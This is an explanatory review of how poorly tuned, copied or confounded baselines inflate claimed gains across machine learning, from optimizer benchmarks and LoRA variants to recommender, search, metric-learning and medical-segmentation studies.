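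To tune all the optimizers thoroughly, they used coordinate descent, which changes one hyperparameter at a time:

1. Start from settings close to those in the optimizer's original paper.
2. Keep all hyperparameters but one fixed, and try every value on a list for that one.
3. Adopt the best value if it lowers the validation loss by more than 0.003.
4. Go on to the next hyperparameter, and stop when no change helps.

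In one example with AdamW, doubling the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282. Halving the batch size then lowered it to 3.263. Tuning one setting at a time takes much less compute than a full grid search, but it can miss improvements that require two changes at once.

Wen and colleagues did the full search for six combinations of model size and training length. For six more, they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. For the largest models they fitted a formula to the twelve results and used it to predict good settings.

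With AdamW properly tuned, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast. The fastest were matrix-based optimizers such as Muon and SOAP, which treat a layer's weights as a matrix and transform the whole update together. Their speedup shrank as models grew. It was about 1.3 times for models with around half a billion weights and only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the Muon model no longer did better on other tasks. After the longest training, it averaged 67.0% on ten language benchmarks, and the AdamW model averaged 67.2%.

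SOAP's designers were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and the 1.4-times speedup they claimed was one of the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. This supports the view that weak baselines caused the larger claims.

Giving every optimizer the same settings would not have solved the problem. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion but about 0.1 for AdamW. In one comparison, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over MARS.

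Even a tuned baseline can be weak if something else in the code is wrong. The designers of Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed twofold speedup, tuned AdamW's learning rate. But their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below half a billion weights.

### Why careful optimizer comparisons disagree

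Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) made a similar effort in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, training about 2,900 models over roughly 30,000 GPU-hours, but got a different ranking. For their largest ordinary transformer, with 720 million weights, the best optimizers were MARS and AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. A version of Muon, a matrix-based optimizer, did worse than both, whereas Wen and colleagues found that matrix-based optimizers beat MARS.

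Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The experiments that Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly used about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens per update, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradient estimates, and AdEMAMix and MARS both reduce that noise, so they should have an advantage when batches are small.

Batch size clearly matters, since several optimizers moved up or down the ranking when Semenov and colleagues changed it. But MARS did poorly in their smallest batches and improved in larger ones, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. It also came second in the 720-million-weight experiment, which used batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues suggest tuning as the explanation for that experiment instead. Semenov and colleagues had carried over learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models,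 while Wen and colleagues generally found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008 at a similar size.

Semenov and colleagues also found that default settings can determine which optimizer performs better. They first compared AdamW with SOAP under settings like those in SOAP's original paper, which came from a popular codebase. When they raised the weight decay, lowered the final learning rate and removed an extra term from the loss, AdamW overtook SOAP.

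Unequal tuning can also hurt the new method. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, from the learning rate to numerical precision. It warns that a new optimizer may do badly if researchers give it AdamW's settings.

A full hyperparameter search at every model size is impractical, so researchers tune a small model and use a rule to adjust its settings for a larger one. A rule that works for AdamW may not work for Muon. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that this explains why Muon's advantage seemed to shrink in larger models.

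Qiu and colleagues tuned four optimizers on a model with 190 million weights and derived a separate rule for adjusting each one's learning rate as the model grows. With these rules, the matrix-based optimizers Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. When the researchers instead adjusted Muon's settings with a rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at the largest size.

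Small tuning errors have such large effects because the loss falls very slowly as computation increases. Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate that the loss *L* depends on computation *C* roughly as

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

A small relative change in loss therefore corresponds to a relative change in computation 20 times as large (1/0.05). If poor settings raise an optimizer's loss by 2%, the optimizer will appear to need about 40% more computation, which is enough to hide a real 1.4x speedup.

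Qiu and colleagues checked the settings of all four optimizers on larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and found no better settings. Wen and colleagues describe a corresponding check only for AdamW, a full search at 1.2 billion weights. This gives some reason to prefer the higher estimate but doesn't settle the question. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), again reports a gain of only about 10% for standard Muon at 1.2 billion weights. A modified version that holds the size of each weight matrix and each update constant gained 20–30%. However, *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference between this version and standard Muon mainly to the effective size of the steps over the course of training.

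Training length can also change which optimizer performs best. Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, tuned the learning rate separately for every optimizer, model size and training length. Muon kept a roughly constant advantage over AdamW, but their largest model had only 253 million weights, too few to test the decline that Wen and colleagues reported. ADANA, an optimizer that averages over a growing stretch of past updates, started well behind Muon but overtook it in the longest runs.

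The best settings also changed with run length. AdamW's running average of squared gradients worked best over about 20 steps in the shortest runs and about 1,280 steps in runs 128 times as long. Researchers who tune AdamW on short runs and reuse those settings for long ones may therefore end up with an undertuned baseline again.

Estimates of the speedup from standard Muon at a little over a billion weights thus range from 1.1 to 1.4 times. Matrix-based optimizers probably have a real advantage over AdamW, but neither group found the twofold speedup that several papers claimed.

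### LoRA variants and the learning rate

In fine-tuning, a single hyperparameter can account for most of an apparent improvement. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to fine-tune a language model. It leaves a layer's original weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds:

*h* = *Wx* + *BAx*

Here *x* is the layer's input and *h* is its output. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and *A* and *B* share an inner dimension (the "rank") of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers, while ordinary fine-tuning trains a million. Researchers have proposed many variants that change the starting values of *A* and *B*, how the layer combines them or how the optimizer updates them. The paper on one variant, PiSSA, reported a gain of around 10% over plain LoRA on a mathematics benchmark.

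*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko et al., 2026) reviews 64 papers on such variants. Of these, 46 report results with a fixed learning rate, and only one considers the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Many of the papers that include tuning report only the best result, so readers can't tell whether the search covered the best values for each method.

Lee and colleagues then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants themselves. The table shows average scores over three runs on mathematics problems for Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google, fine-tuned with plain LoRA and with PiSSA at a batch size of 64.

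| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% | 4.6 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% | 3.1 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% | −1.4 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% | −4.3 |
| Each method's best | 20.5% | 20.7% | 0.2 |

Depending on the learning rate, someone could report that PiSSA beats LoRA by 4.6 points or loses to it by 4.3. With each method at its best, the lead is 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. In a similar test of all ten methods on another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the best method beat the worst by 0.84 points. Across the models and tasks that Lee and colleagues tested, the gaps were mostly below 2 points.

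They explain the different learning rates by the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends as the weights change. Where the bend is sharp, a large step overshoots, so the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the greatest curvature. PiSSA initializes *A* and *B* from the largest components of the original weights. On Qwen3-0.6B, this starting point had about 10 times the curvature of plain LoRA's, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth as high.

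*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found the same pattern. At a very low learning rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 52.8% for plain LoRA. LoRA-GA's first gradients are about a hundred times as large as plain LoRA's, which partly makes up for a learning rate that is too low. Over the whole range of learning rates, however, plain LoRA's best score was higher than most variants'.

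A variant may still be useful if it works with settings that ruin plain LoRA. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Llama-2-7B with a learning rate of 0.0011, PiSSA still scored 27.8% on mathematics and 26.9% on programming, while every other method scored nearly zero on at least one of the two. This helps people who can do only a few runs, but it is different from the higher peak accuracy that papers usually claim. Some variants may also have higher peak accuracy. Lee and colleagues point to LoRA-One, which they did not test, because its designers reported a lead of about 2% even after searching widely over learning rates.

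## When baseline scores are copied from earlier papers

A poorly tuned baseline first distorts the paper in which it appears. Other researchers can then copy its score into their own tables, where it favors models invented later. If the copied score is 5 points too low, every paper that uses it overstates its new model's lead over the old one by 5 points. The new models may still be in the right order among themselves, so published scores can rise year after year even if none of the new models beats a well-trained old one.

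### Old recommendation methods on MovieLens 10M

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, found this pattern in recommender systems. They studied MovieLens 10M, a collection of ten million film ratings. Researchers hide a random tenth of the ratings, train a model on the rest, and measure its error on the hidden ones:

RMSE = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*r̂* − *r*)²]

Here *r* is a hidden rating, *r̂* is the model's prediction, and *N* is the number of hidden ratings. Lower is better.

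The standard older method is matrix factorization. It learns a list of numbers for each user and each film, and predicts that user *u* will give film *i* the rating

*r̂*ᵤᵢ = μ + *b*ᵤ + *c*ᵢ + *p*ᵤ · *q*ᵢ

The average rating is μ, and *b* and *c* correct for generous users and well-liked films. The product of the lists *p* and *q* measures how well the film suits the user. Researchers can fit these numbers by gradient descent, or use a Bayesian method that averages the predictions of many plausible sets of numbers.

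Over about five years, leading conferences published a series of papers on new methods, which listed much higher errors for matrix factorization than for the new methods. Rendle and colleagues then reran matrix factorization.

| Method | Error in earlier papers | Error when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorization, Bayesian | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
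| MRMA (2017), the best of the new methods | 0.7634 | Not rerun |

MRMA's lead over Bayesian matrix factorization went from 0.0563 to nothing.

The old scores had looked suspicious before anyone reran the baselines. The two scores for gradient descent differ by 0.023, even though they belong to essentially the same method under two names. That gap is larger than the 0.018 by which the best new methods had improved between 2013 and 2017. The Bayesian version had been the best way to fit matrix factorization on an earlier set of film ratings, but it ranked near the bottom on this benchmark. All nine baseline scores that Rendle and colleagues list came from three papers, each of which introduced its own method, and the 0.8197 appeared in two of them.

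Rendle and colleagues got better results without extensive tuning, and choosing a good range to search seems to have mattered more than trying many settings. For gradient descent, they tried only eight combinations of learning rate and regularization, from a range that had worked on the earlier ratings. They represented each user and each film with up to 512 numbers, more than many researchers would use, but with 64 the error was still only 0.7756.

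Rendle and colleagues also added extensions that were about a decade old. Using the date of each rating lowered the Bayesian model's error to 0.7587, and also using which users had rated which films lowered it to 0.7485. The model had a small advantage in the last result because its input included which films each user had rated in the test set, though not the ratings. Rendle and colleagues included this information to follow the convention of an earlier contest, and they report slightly higher errors without it.

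The usual safeguards did not catch the weak baselines. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorization, but the rerun lowered its error by 0.0564, about 140 times as much. The standard deviation measures only how much scores vary between runs of the same setup, and it can be small even when the setup is poor. Public code and a hyperparameter search don't guarantee a good setup either. Rendle and colleagues suspect that people who know a method well take small steps, such as centering the ratings or shuffling the data, that others leave out.

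They did not retune the new methods and accept that those might improve too.

### The Netflix Prize and the reward for novelty

The earlier ratings came from the Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009. Netflix offered a prize to the first team that could predict ratings with 10% less error than Netflix's own recommender system. Teams submitted predictions for hidden ratings and saw their scores on a public leaderboard.

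Contestants kept improving plain matrix factorization. An early version by Simon Funk had an error of 0.93 on the validation ratings, equivalent to about 0.923 on the somewhat easier leaderboard ratings. Later versions reached 0.8985. This improvement of roughly 0.025 was large by the contest's standards. The leading entry took a year to improve from 0.8712 to 0.8616, even though it combined many models.

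Rendle and colleagues attribute the difference between the two benchmarks to incentives. The contest rewarded low error regardless of the method, and the surest way to achieve it was to improve a known method. Academic reviewers look for novelty, so good results with old methods are hard to publish and researchers have little reason to pursue them. Like the contest, MovieLens 10M had public data and a fixed scoring rule, but researchers gained little by correcting its baselines.

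Two benchmarks are too few to isolate the effect of incentives, since the contest also attracted far more attention. But the explanation fits the finding that the methods that did best in the contest also did best on MovieLens 10M once Rendle and colleagues ran them properly.

They think authors should run fewer baselines themselves and instead copy scores from standard benchmarks where many groups have already tuned the old methods, because a copied score is reliable if people had a reason to improve it.

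Researchers now have somewhat more reason to rerun old work, because RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, opened a reproducibility track in 2020. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, count 2 papers in its first year and 22 in 2025. The track grew partly because it began accepting data sets, software and surveys in 2023. Of the 29 papers up to 2024, 15 reproduce a specific earlier paper. In 2026 the organizers narrowed the track again and asked that reproductions offer new insights beyond rerunning an experiment. A rerun that only confirms an old score may therefore not qualify, though one that overturns a ranking should.

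A stricter change would be to stop counting a new variant of a method as a contribution in itself. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* proposes this for tabular-data variants of SMOTE, a 2002 technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class. In papers that introduce a variant, the variant beats the original in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. But independent studies find that the gains shrink with stronger classifiers and better-tuned decision thresholds.

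### Weak comparisons in document search

In research on document search, authors often chose weak baselines even when better scores had been published. Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, contrasts this with language research, where authors usually copy the results table from the best earlier paper and add a row. Copying can therefore help by keeping strong competitors in the table as well as weak ones.

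Lin used Robust04, a collection of news articles with about 250 queries. For each query, human judges have marked documents as relevant or not. The score is average precision. At each relevant document in a query's ranked results, researchers calculate the share of results up to that point that are relevant. They average these shares for each query, then average over all queries. A perfect ranking scores 1.

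Lin tuned an old two-step search method and compared it with two recent papers on neural networks for search. The first step, BM25, ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The second, RM3, adds characteristic words from the top results to the query and searches again.

| | Paper's best older baseline | Paper's best neural model | Lin's tuned older method |
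|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 0.287 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Second paper | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.299 |

Lin picked these papers as illustrations, so they can't show how common the problem was. The second paper's main experiments also used a different collection. He attributes most of the difference to tuning and the rest to small choices in the software, such as how it splits text into words.

He describes the incentives as a collective action problem. A research group that insists on strong baselines will find it harder to show an improvement, and will publish less for the same effort unless all the other groups insist on strong baselines too.

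*Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) then checked how common weak baselines were, using 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 with usable Robust04 scores.

- In 36 papers (33%), the baseline scored below the median entry in the original 2004 evaluation.
- In 65 papers (60%), even the best result was below what BM25 with RM3 achieves at default settings.
- Only 6 papers beat the best entry from 2004, which scored 0.333.
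- The highest score, 0.369, dates from 2009, and the scores show no clear upward trend.

Some of these papers were meant to achieve something else, such as faster search, so a low score isn't always a failure. But papers that were meant to produce better rankings could report an improvement over their baseline without improving on the best existing results.

Yang and colleagues also added five neural models to a tuned version of the older method. Only one, DRMM, improved it significantly, from 0.299 to 0.313 in one test and from 0.303 to 0.315 in another. DRMM's original paper had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279, so the gain over the stronger baseline was about half the published one. Yang and colleagues used one software package's versions of the five models, which might be worse than the originals. But *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that later researchers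 got the same overall result with more models and completely different code.

Neural search improved soon afterwards, with pretrained transformers such as BERT. Lin withdrew his skepticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), written a year after his first article. His criticism of the earlier comparisons can still be right, because the progress he welcomed came from later models.

### One weak implementation in metric learning

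The clearest example of a bad score that spread by copying comes from metric learning, which trains a network to represent each image as a point, with images of the same class close together. Researchers compare loss functions for this task in results tables, much as they compare architectures.

Two of the oldest are the contrastive loss and the triplet loss:

*L*(contrastive) = [*d*ₚ − *m*ₚ]₊ + [*m*ₙ − *d*ₙ]₊

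*L*(triplet) = [*d*ₚ − *d*ₙ + *m*]₊

Here *d*ₚ is the distance between two images of the same class, *d*ₙ is the distance between images of different classes, and [ ]₊ replaces a negative value with zero. The contrastive loss pushes matching pairs closer than a limit *m*ₚ and other pairs farther apart than *m*ₙ. The triplet loss compares an image with a matching and a non-matching one, and pushes *d*ₙ to exceed *d*ₚ by at least a margin *m*.

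Many papers on newer losses reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper. Its implementation used only *N*/2 pairs or *N*/3 triplets from a batch of *N* images, so a batch of 32 gave 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of implementing the two losses themselves.

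Musgrave and colleagues trained the same network with each of 13 losses. They tuned each loss automatically for 50 rounds, without using the test set, and then averaged ten training runs. The table shows how often a test image's nearest neighbor belonged to the same class.

| Data set | Contrastive (2006) | Triplet (2006) | Best newer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 68.1% | 64.2% | 67.7% |
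| Cars196 (cars) | 81.8% | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.1% | 72.7% | 76.2% |

The published scores rise steeply over the years, while Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend in their own results as a relatively flat line. That description slightly understates the progress. On the cars and products datasets, the best newer loss beats the contrastive loss by 3 to 4 points, well beyond the variation between runs. These are relative gains of 4–5%, compared with the claims of more than 100%.

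The published trend was steep partly because of copied scores and partly because some papers used a stronger network or tuned on the test set. The rerun wasn't perfectly fair to every loss. FastAP, a newer one, did poorly with batches of 32 images but caught up on CUB200 with batches of 256.

### How common low baseline scores are in graph learning

These reruns date from 2018 to 2020, but low baseline scores are still common. Ritzert reported in 2026 that 67.1% of graph learning papers had at least one baseline score significantly below an earlier one for the same method. That percentage depends on how he decides which differences are significant.

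If both papers give standard deviations, he compares the scores with Welch's *t*-test:

*t* = (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *x̄* is a paper's average score for the method, *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of runs. A difference counts if it is significant at the 5% level. When the number of runs is unknown, Ritzert assumes four. With four runs on each side and standard deviations of 0.5 points, two scores have to differ by about 0.9 points to count.

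About one in five papers gives no standard deviations. If only one of the two papers reports them, Ritzert checks whether the other paper's score falls outside the 95% confidence interval. If neither does, he counts any difference, so his count probably includes some noise.

He does not correct for the number of comparisons, so the 67.1% is hard to interpret. Even if two results are equally good, the earlier one will test as significantly better about 2.5% of the time. A paper with 30 independent comparisons would have about a 53% chance of at least one such false alarm. The share of individual results is more informative. Among all comparable results, 16.8% were significantly below an earlier score, or 24.8% if later papers count too. Chance may inflate these figures as well, because popular baselines have many published scores and a result is counted if just one of them is significantly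 better.

To measure how much a low score matters, Ritzert divides the gap between the two scores by the distance to the best method:

severity = |paper's score − best score for the same method| / |paper's score − best score for any method|

Suppose one paper reports 80% for a baseline, another reports 84% for the same baseline, and the best method of any kind scores 86%. The severity is 4/6, or 67%, because the better score closes two-thirds of the baseline's distance to the top. In 38.5% of the cases, the better score closes at least half of that distance. This share ranges from 26.2% on networks of scientific citations to 75.0% on a benchmark for long-range links, where retuned older networks have done very well. But where all methods score nearly the same, even a tiny gap between the reported scores can produce a high severity.

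In a check of ten papers, 99.2% of the results the language model extracted were correct, but it extracted only 63.9% of those it should have. Missed results probably make the problem look smaller, since a better score can't be counted if it isn't in the collection. Differences in evaluation rules can make the problem look larger, and so can Ritzert's matching by name, which treats "GCN" and "GCN (tuned)" as the same method.

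The figures include both low scores that authors copied and those from their own poorly tuned runs. Copying probably accounts for some of them, because the rates are lower on the Open Graph Benchmark, where a public leaderboard makes good scores easy to find.

### Gains measured against stored scores

Researchers can also take a baseline from the accuracies stored in a public collection of models, as in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*. The new methods in this study are training recipes that use different learning rates for different layers, so they have the same architecture as the baseline.

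A language model wrote new recipes for 25 image classifiers, and the researchers measured the gains against the stored accuracies. They then retrained 19 of the classifiers without the new recipes. For four classifiers that a search had selected, the stored accuracies were 12.8 points too low on average, and correcting them turned an apparent gain of 9.0 points into a loss of 3.9. For the 13 that the search had not selected, the stored and retrained accuracies differed by only 1.4 points on average.

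The study's estimate that about a fifth of a gain remains after retraining comes from a fitted line, in percentage points:

gain over retrained model = 0.214 × gain over stored score − 1.9

The one-fifth figure is only the slope of the line (0.214), and the formula also subtracts a constant. An apparent gain of 5 points therefore becomes a loss of 0.8, and only apparent gains above about 9 points leave any improvement. The correlation is also weak, at 0.43, and with 19 classifiers it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers warn that the factor comes from a single protocol and may not apply to other collections.

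The effect of selection is better supported. A low stored score makes a new recipe look better, so anyone who picks the largest apparent gains will tend to pick the models with the worst baselines. The same could happen in publishing if reviewers prefer larger improvements.

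## When the new design arrives with other improvements

Even an accurate, well-tuned baseline can give a misleading comparison if the new model differs from it in several ways. A paper may introduce a new kind of layer in a model that also has a better encoder, more training data or a different loss. Because the layer and the other changes always occur together, readers can't tell from the scores how much each one contributed.

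As with a new training recipe, researchers can separate the effects only by training the missing combination, which here is a model with the other improvements but without the new layer. If the layer's effect depends on those improvements, they also need a model with the layer alone.

### Confounded comparisons in medical imaging

Segmentation software labels each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a medical scan, for example as kidney, tumor or background. The standard architecture is the U-Net, a convolutional network from 2015. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the scan step by step while extracting features. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the result to full size, and links between the halves preserve fine detail. The usual score is the Dice coefficient:

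Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

*A* is the set of voxels that the network assigns to an organ or tumor, and *B* is the set that a human expert assigned to it. Perfect agreement gives 100%.

In 2018 a group at the German Cancer Research Center released nnU-Net, software that configures and trains a U-Net for each new data set. Other researchers then published transformer and Mamba networks with higher reported scores. In *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the same group retrained many of these networks and found that papers had often combined a new architecture with extra training data, pretraining, more computation or the averaged predictions of 20 networks.

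Their own experiments show how much such changes can matter. Each row below compares two versions of one type of network.

| What changed | Network and data set | Dice before | Dice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on other scans | STU-Net L, kidney tumors (KiTS) | 85.8% | 88.3% |
| Settings for a larger memory budget | nnU-Net with a residual encoder, kidney tumors (KiTS) | 86.8% | 88.7% |
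| Voxel size of the input | nnU-Net with a residual encoder, heart (ACDC) | 91.7% | 92.6% |
| Training software, from Auto3DSeg to nnU-Net | SwinUNETR, kidney tumors (KiTS) | 52.8% | 81.3% |

When the residual nnU-Net used the same voxel size as MedNeXt, a newer convolutional network, MedNeXt's lead on the heart scans almost disappeared, at 92.65% to 92.64%. On a set of abdominal scans, the same change cut MedNeXt's lead from 1.35 points to 0.69. The software also adjusted how much of a scan the network processes at once, so even this test did not isolate the effect of voxel size.

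Comparisons of pretraining methods have a similar problem. *MedNeXt-v2* (Roy, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4 of 11 studies of large-scale pretraining compared their model with other pretrained models. The rest compared theirs only with models trained from scratch, which can show that pretraining helps but not that one pretrained architecture or method is better than another.

For their main comparison, Isensee and colleagues used six data sets with 30 to 1,251 scans each. They split each data set into five parts and trained every network five times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. They trained each network on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory. All started from scratch except the Auto3DSeg version of SwinUNETR, which loads pretrained weights by default.

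In "nnU-Net Revisited", all four transformers trained in the nnU-Net framework scored below the original nnU-Net on five of the six data sets. On kidney tumors, one of the data sets the paper considers best for comparing methods, they scored 1.5 to 10.2 points lower. "nnU-Net Revisited" concludes that the transformers fail to match nnU-Net, which is slightly too strong, because two of them beat it on the heart scans. Some of the transformers might also have done better with tuning, since most used default settings and the learning rate was lowered only when training failed.

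### U-Mamba with its Mamba layers switched off

The clearest case of confounding in their study is U-Mamba. Ma, Li and Wang (2024) argued that convolutional networks and transformers both struggle to connect distant parts of an image, because convolutions work on small neighborhoods and attention takes a lot of computation. They therefore added Mamba layers to a U-Net.

U-Mamba also had residual connections in its encoder, which the original nnU-Net lacked. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. Isensee and colleagues trained the same residual network without Mamba layers, a version missing from the U-Mamba paper. They compared it with two versions of U-Mamba, one with Mamba layers throughout the encoder and one with them only in the bottleneck, where the image is smallest.

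| Data set | Original nnU-Net | Residual network without Mamba | Mamba in the bottleneck | Mamba in the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal organs) | 83.08% | 83.69% | 83.51% | 82.41% |
| ACDC (heart) | 91.54% | 91.89% | 91.79% | 91.22% |
| LiTS (liver tumors) | 80.09% | 80.57% | 80.40% | 80.27% |
| BraTS (brain tumors) | 91.24% | 91.26% | 91.26% | 90.91% |
| KiTS (kidney tumors) | 86.04% | 85.98% | 86.22% | 86.34% |
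| AMOS (abdominal organs) | 88.64% | 89.04% | 89.13% | 88.38% |
| Average | 86.77% | 87.07% | 87.05% | 86.59% |

The residual network without Mamba averaged 0.30 points more than the original nnU-Net. Adding Mamba to the bottleneck lowered the average by 0.02 points, and adding it throughout the encoder lowered the average by 0.48. Isensee and colleagues conclude that the Mamba layers have no effect and that the reported gains came from the residual U-Net.

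Kidney tumors are a partial exception. On these, the residual network did no better than the original nnU-Net, and the Mamba versions led it by 0.24 and 0.36 points. Both leads are small compared with the standard deviation across the five test parts, which is 2 to 3 points. Some of that variation arises because certain parts contain harder scans, which lower every network's score. A part-by-part comparison might therefore detect a small benefit, but Isensee and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations.

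Using Mamba throughout the encoder also roughly doubled the training time, from 24 to 47 hours, and the memory use. The residual network itself took 15 hours longer to train than the original nnU-Net, which needed 9 hours. But nnU-Net's own residual version averaged 87.15% after 12 hours, so the extra training time doesn't seem to explain the gain.

### Later tests of Mamba in medical images

Two groups outside the German Cancer Research Center published similar comparisons in 2025. In *Is Long Range Sequential Modeling Necessary For Colorectal Tumor Segmentation?*, Srivastava, Biswas and colleagues (2025) replaced the Mamba layers in SegMamba, a network for three-dimensional scans, with gated convolutions and left the rest of the architecture unchanged. In a gated convolution, one set of features controls how much of another passes through.

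On colorectal tumors, the convolutional version, which doesn't use Mamba, scored 52.0% and SegMamba scored 39.9%. This test used only 21 patients, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On abdominal organs, the scores were 83.4% and 81.8%. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that small tumors require local detail, while links between distant regions are useful for organs. Their results don't support the claim about organs, because the convolutional version scored higher there too.

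*From Claims to Evidence* (Mohammadi Kazaj, Baj and colleagues, 2025) compared convolutional, transformer and Mamba networks on six data sets, from microscope images to whole-body scans. All the networks had the same preprocessing, loss, data augmentation and number of epochs. On abdominal CT scans, nnU-Net and a Mamba network called SwinUMamba both scored 78%, while two transformers scored 47% and 60%. The researchers' own hybrid of Mamba and convolutions reached 80%, but on most data sets it was not significantly different from nnU-Net. The Mamba networks took about 5 to 20 times as long to train.

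These results agree with Isensee and colleagues' finding that Mamba roughly ties with convolution but needs more compute. They are weaker evidence of how good transformers can be, because all the networks trained for only 250 epochs and worked on 2D slices, and the researchers used a single split into training and validation data.

More recent papers have tested individual Mamba layers inside their own networks. *LCM-UNet* (2026), which outlines skin lesions, removed Mamba from one stage of the decoder. The Dice score fell by 0.03 points and the computation in Mamba layers by 63%. According to the paper, such a small difference doesn't prove the two versions equivalent. Mamba also remained in other stages, so the result doesn't show that the network could do without it.

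*A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026), on brain tumors before and after treatment, reports a larger effect. Its Mamba block scans the image along all three axes. When the researchers replaced it with a simple Mamba block that reads the whole image as one long sequence, the average Dice score fell to 79.9%, with a significant drop for one of the labeled regions. Both versions contain Mamba, so the result is evidence about how to arrange Mamba layers but doesn't show whether convolutions would do as well.

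The largest comparison so far, *U-Bench* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), covers 100 variants of the U-Net. It trained them on 20 sets of two-dimensional images, and over 80% were not significantly better than the original U-Net. The variants did better on eight further data sets not used for training. In three-quarters of the image types, more than half of the variants that beat the U-Net on these data sets did so significantly.

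Tang and colleagues think newer architectures generalize better because they can connect distant parts of an image. But they used each variant's official settings and, where available, its pretrained weights. Pretraining may explain some of the advantage on new data, the same kind of confounding that Isensee and colleagues described. To separate the effects of architecture and pretraining, someone would have to give the original U-Net comparable pretraining.

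### How transformers caught up in medical imaging

*Primus* (Wald, Roy and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as Isensee and colleagues, examined nine well-known transformers for medical segmentation. Most contained many convolutions. SwinUNETR had 1.9 times as many weights outside its transformer blocks as an entire nnU-Net has.

Wald and colleagues replaced each network's transformer blocks with a step that passes its input on unchanged. Six of the nine networks lost less than 3% of their performance, and some improved. The networks that clearly depended on their transformers were among the weakest overall. Increasing the training set to 1,000 scans made the transformer blocks more useful in only four of the nine networks.

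They then designed a new transformer, Primus. A transformer for images divides its input into pieces called tokens. On four development data sets, an ordinary transformer with tokens of 16 × 16 × 16 voxels scored 77.0%. Reducing the tokens to 8 × 8 × 8 voxels raised the score to 79.4%, and a better way of encoding their relative positions raised it to 87.3%, by far the largest improvement. The poor scores of earlier transformers were therefore weak evidence against transformers in general.

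Primus makes each token with a simple projection of the voxels. A second version, PrimusV2, uses a short series of convolutional blocks instead. Wald and colleagues tested both on the development data sets, leaving out the part they had used for design decisions, and on five data sets they had not used before. The table gives average Dice scores.

| Network | Type | Four development sets | Five other sets | All nine |
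|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedNeXt-L | Convolutional | 88.0% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| nnU-Net, residual (L) | Convolutional | 87.8% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| PrimusV2-M | Transformer with convolutional tokens | 87.9% | 76.3% | 81.4% |
| nnU-Net, default | Convolutional | 86.3% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| CoTr | Older transformer hybrid | 85.4% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| SegMamba | Mamba hybrid | 84.7% | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| Primus-M | Transformer | 86.6% | 73.1% | 79.1% |

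On average, PrimusV2 matches but does not outperform the best convolutional networks. Its lead over the default nnU-Net comes entirely from the development data sets. The residual nnU-Net shows nearly the same pattern, so the reason may be that the five other data sets are less sensitive to differences between good networks, rather than that PrimusV2 overfits the development sets.

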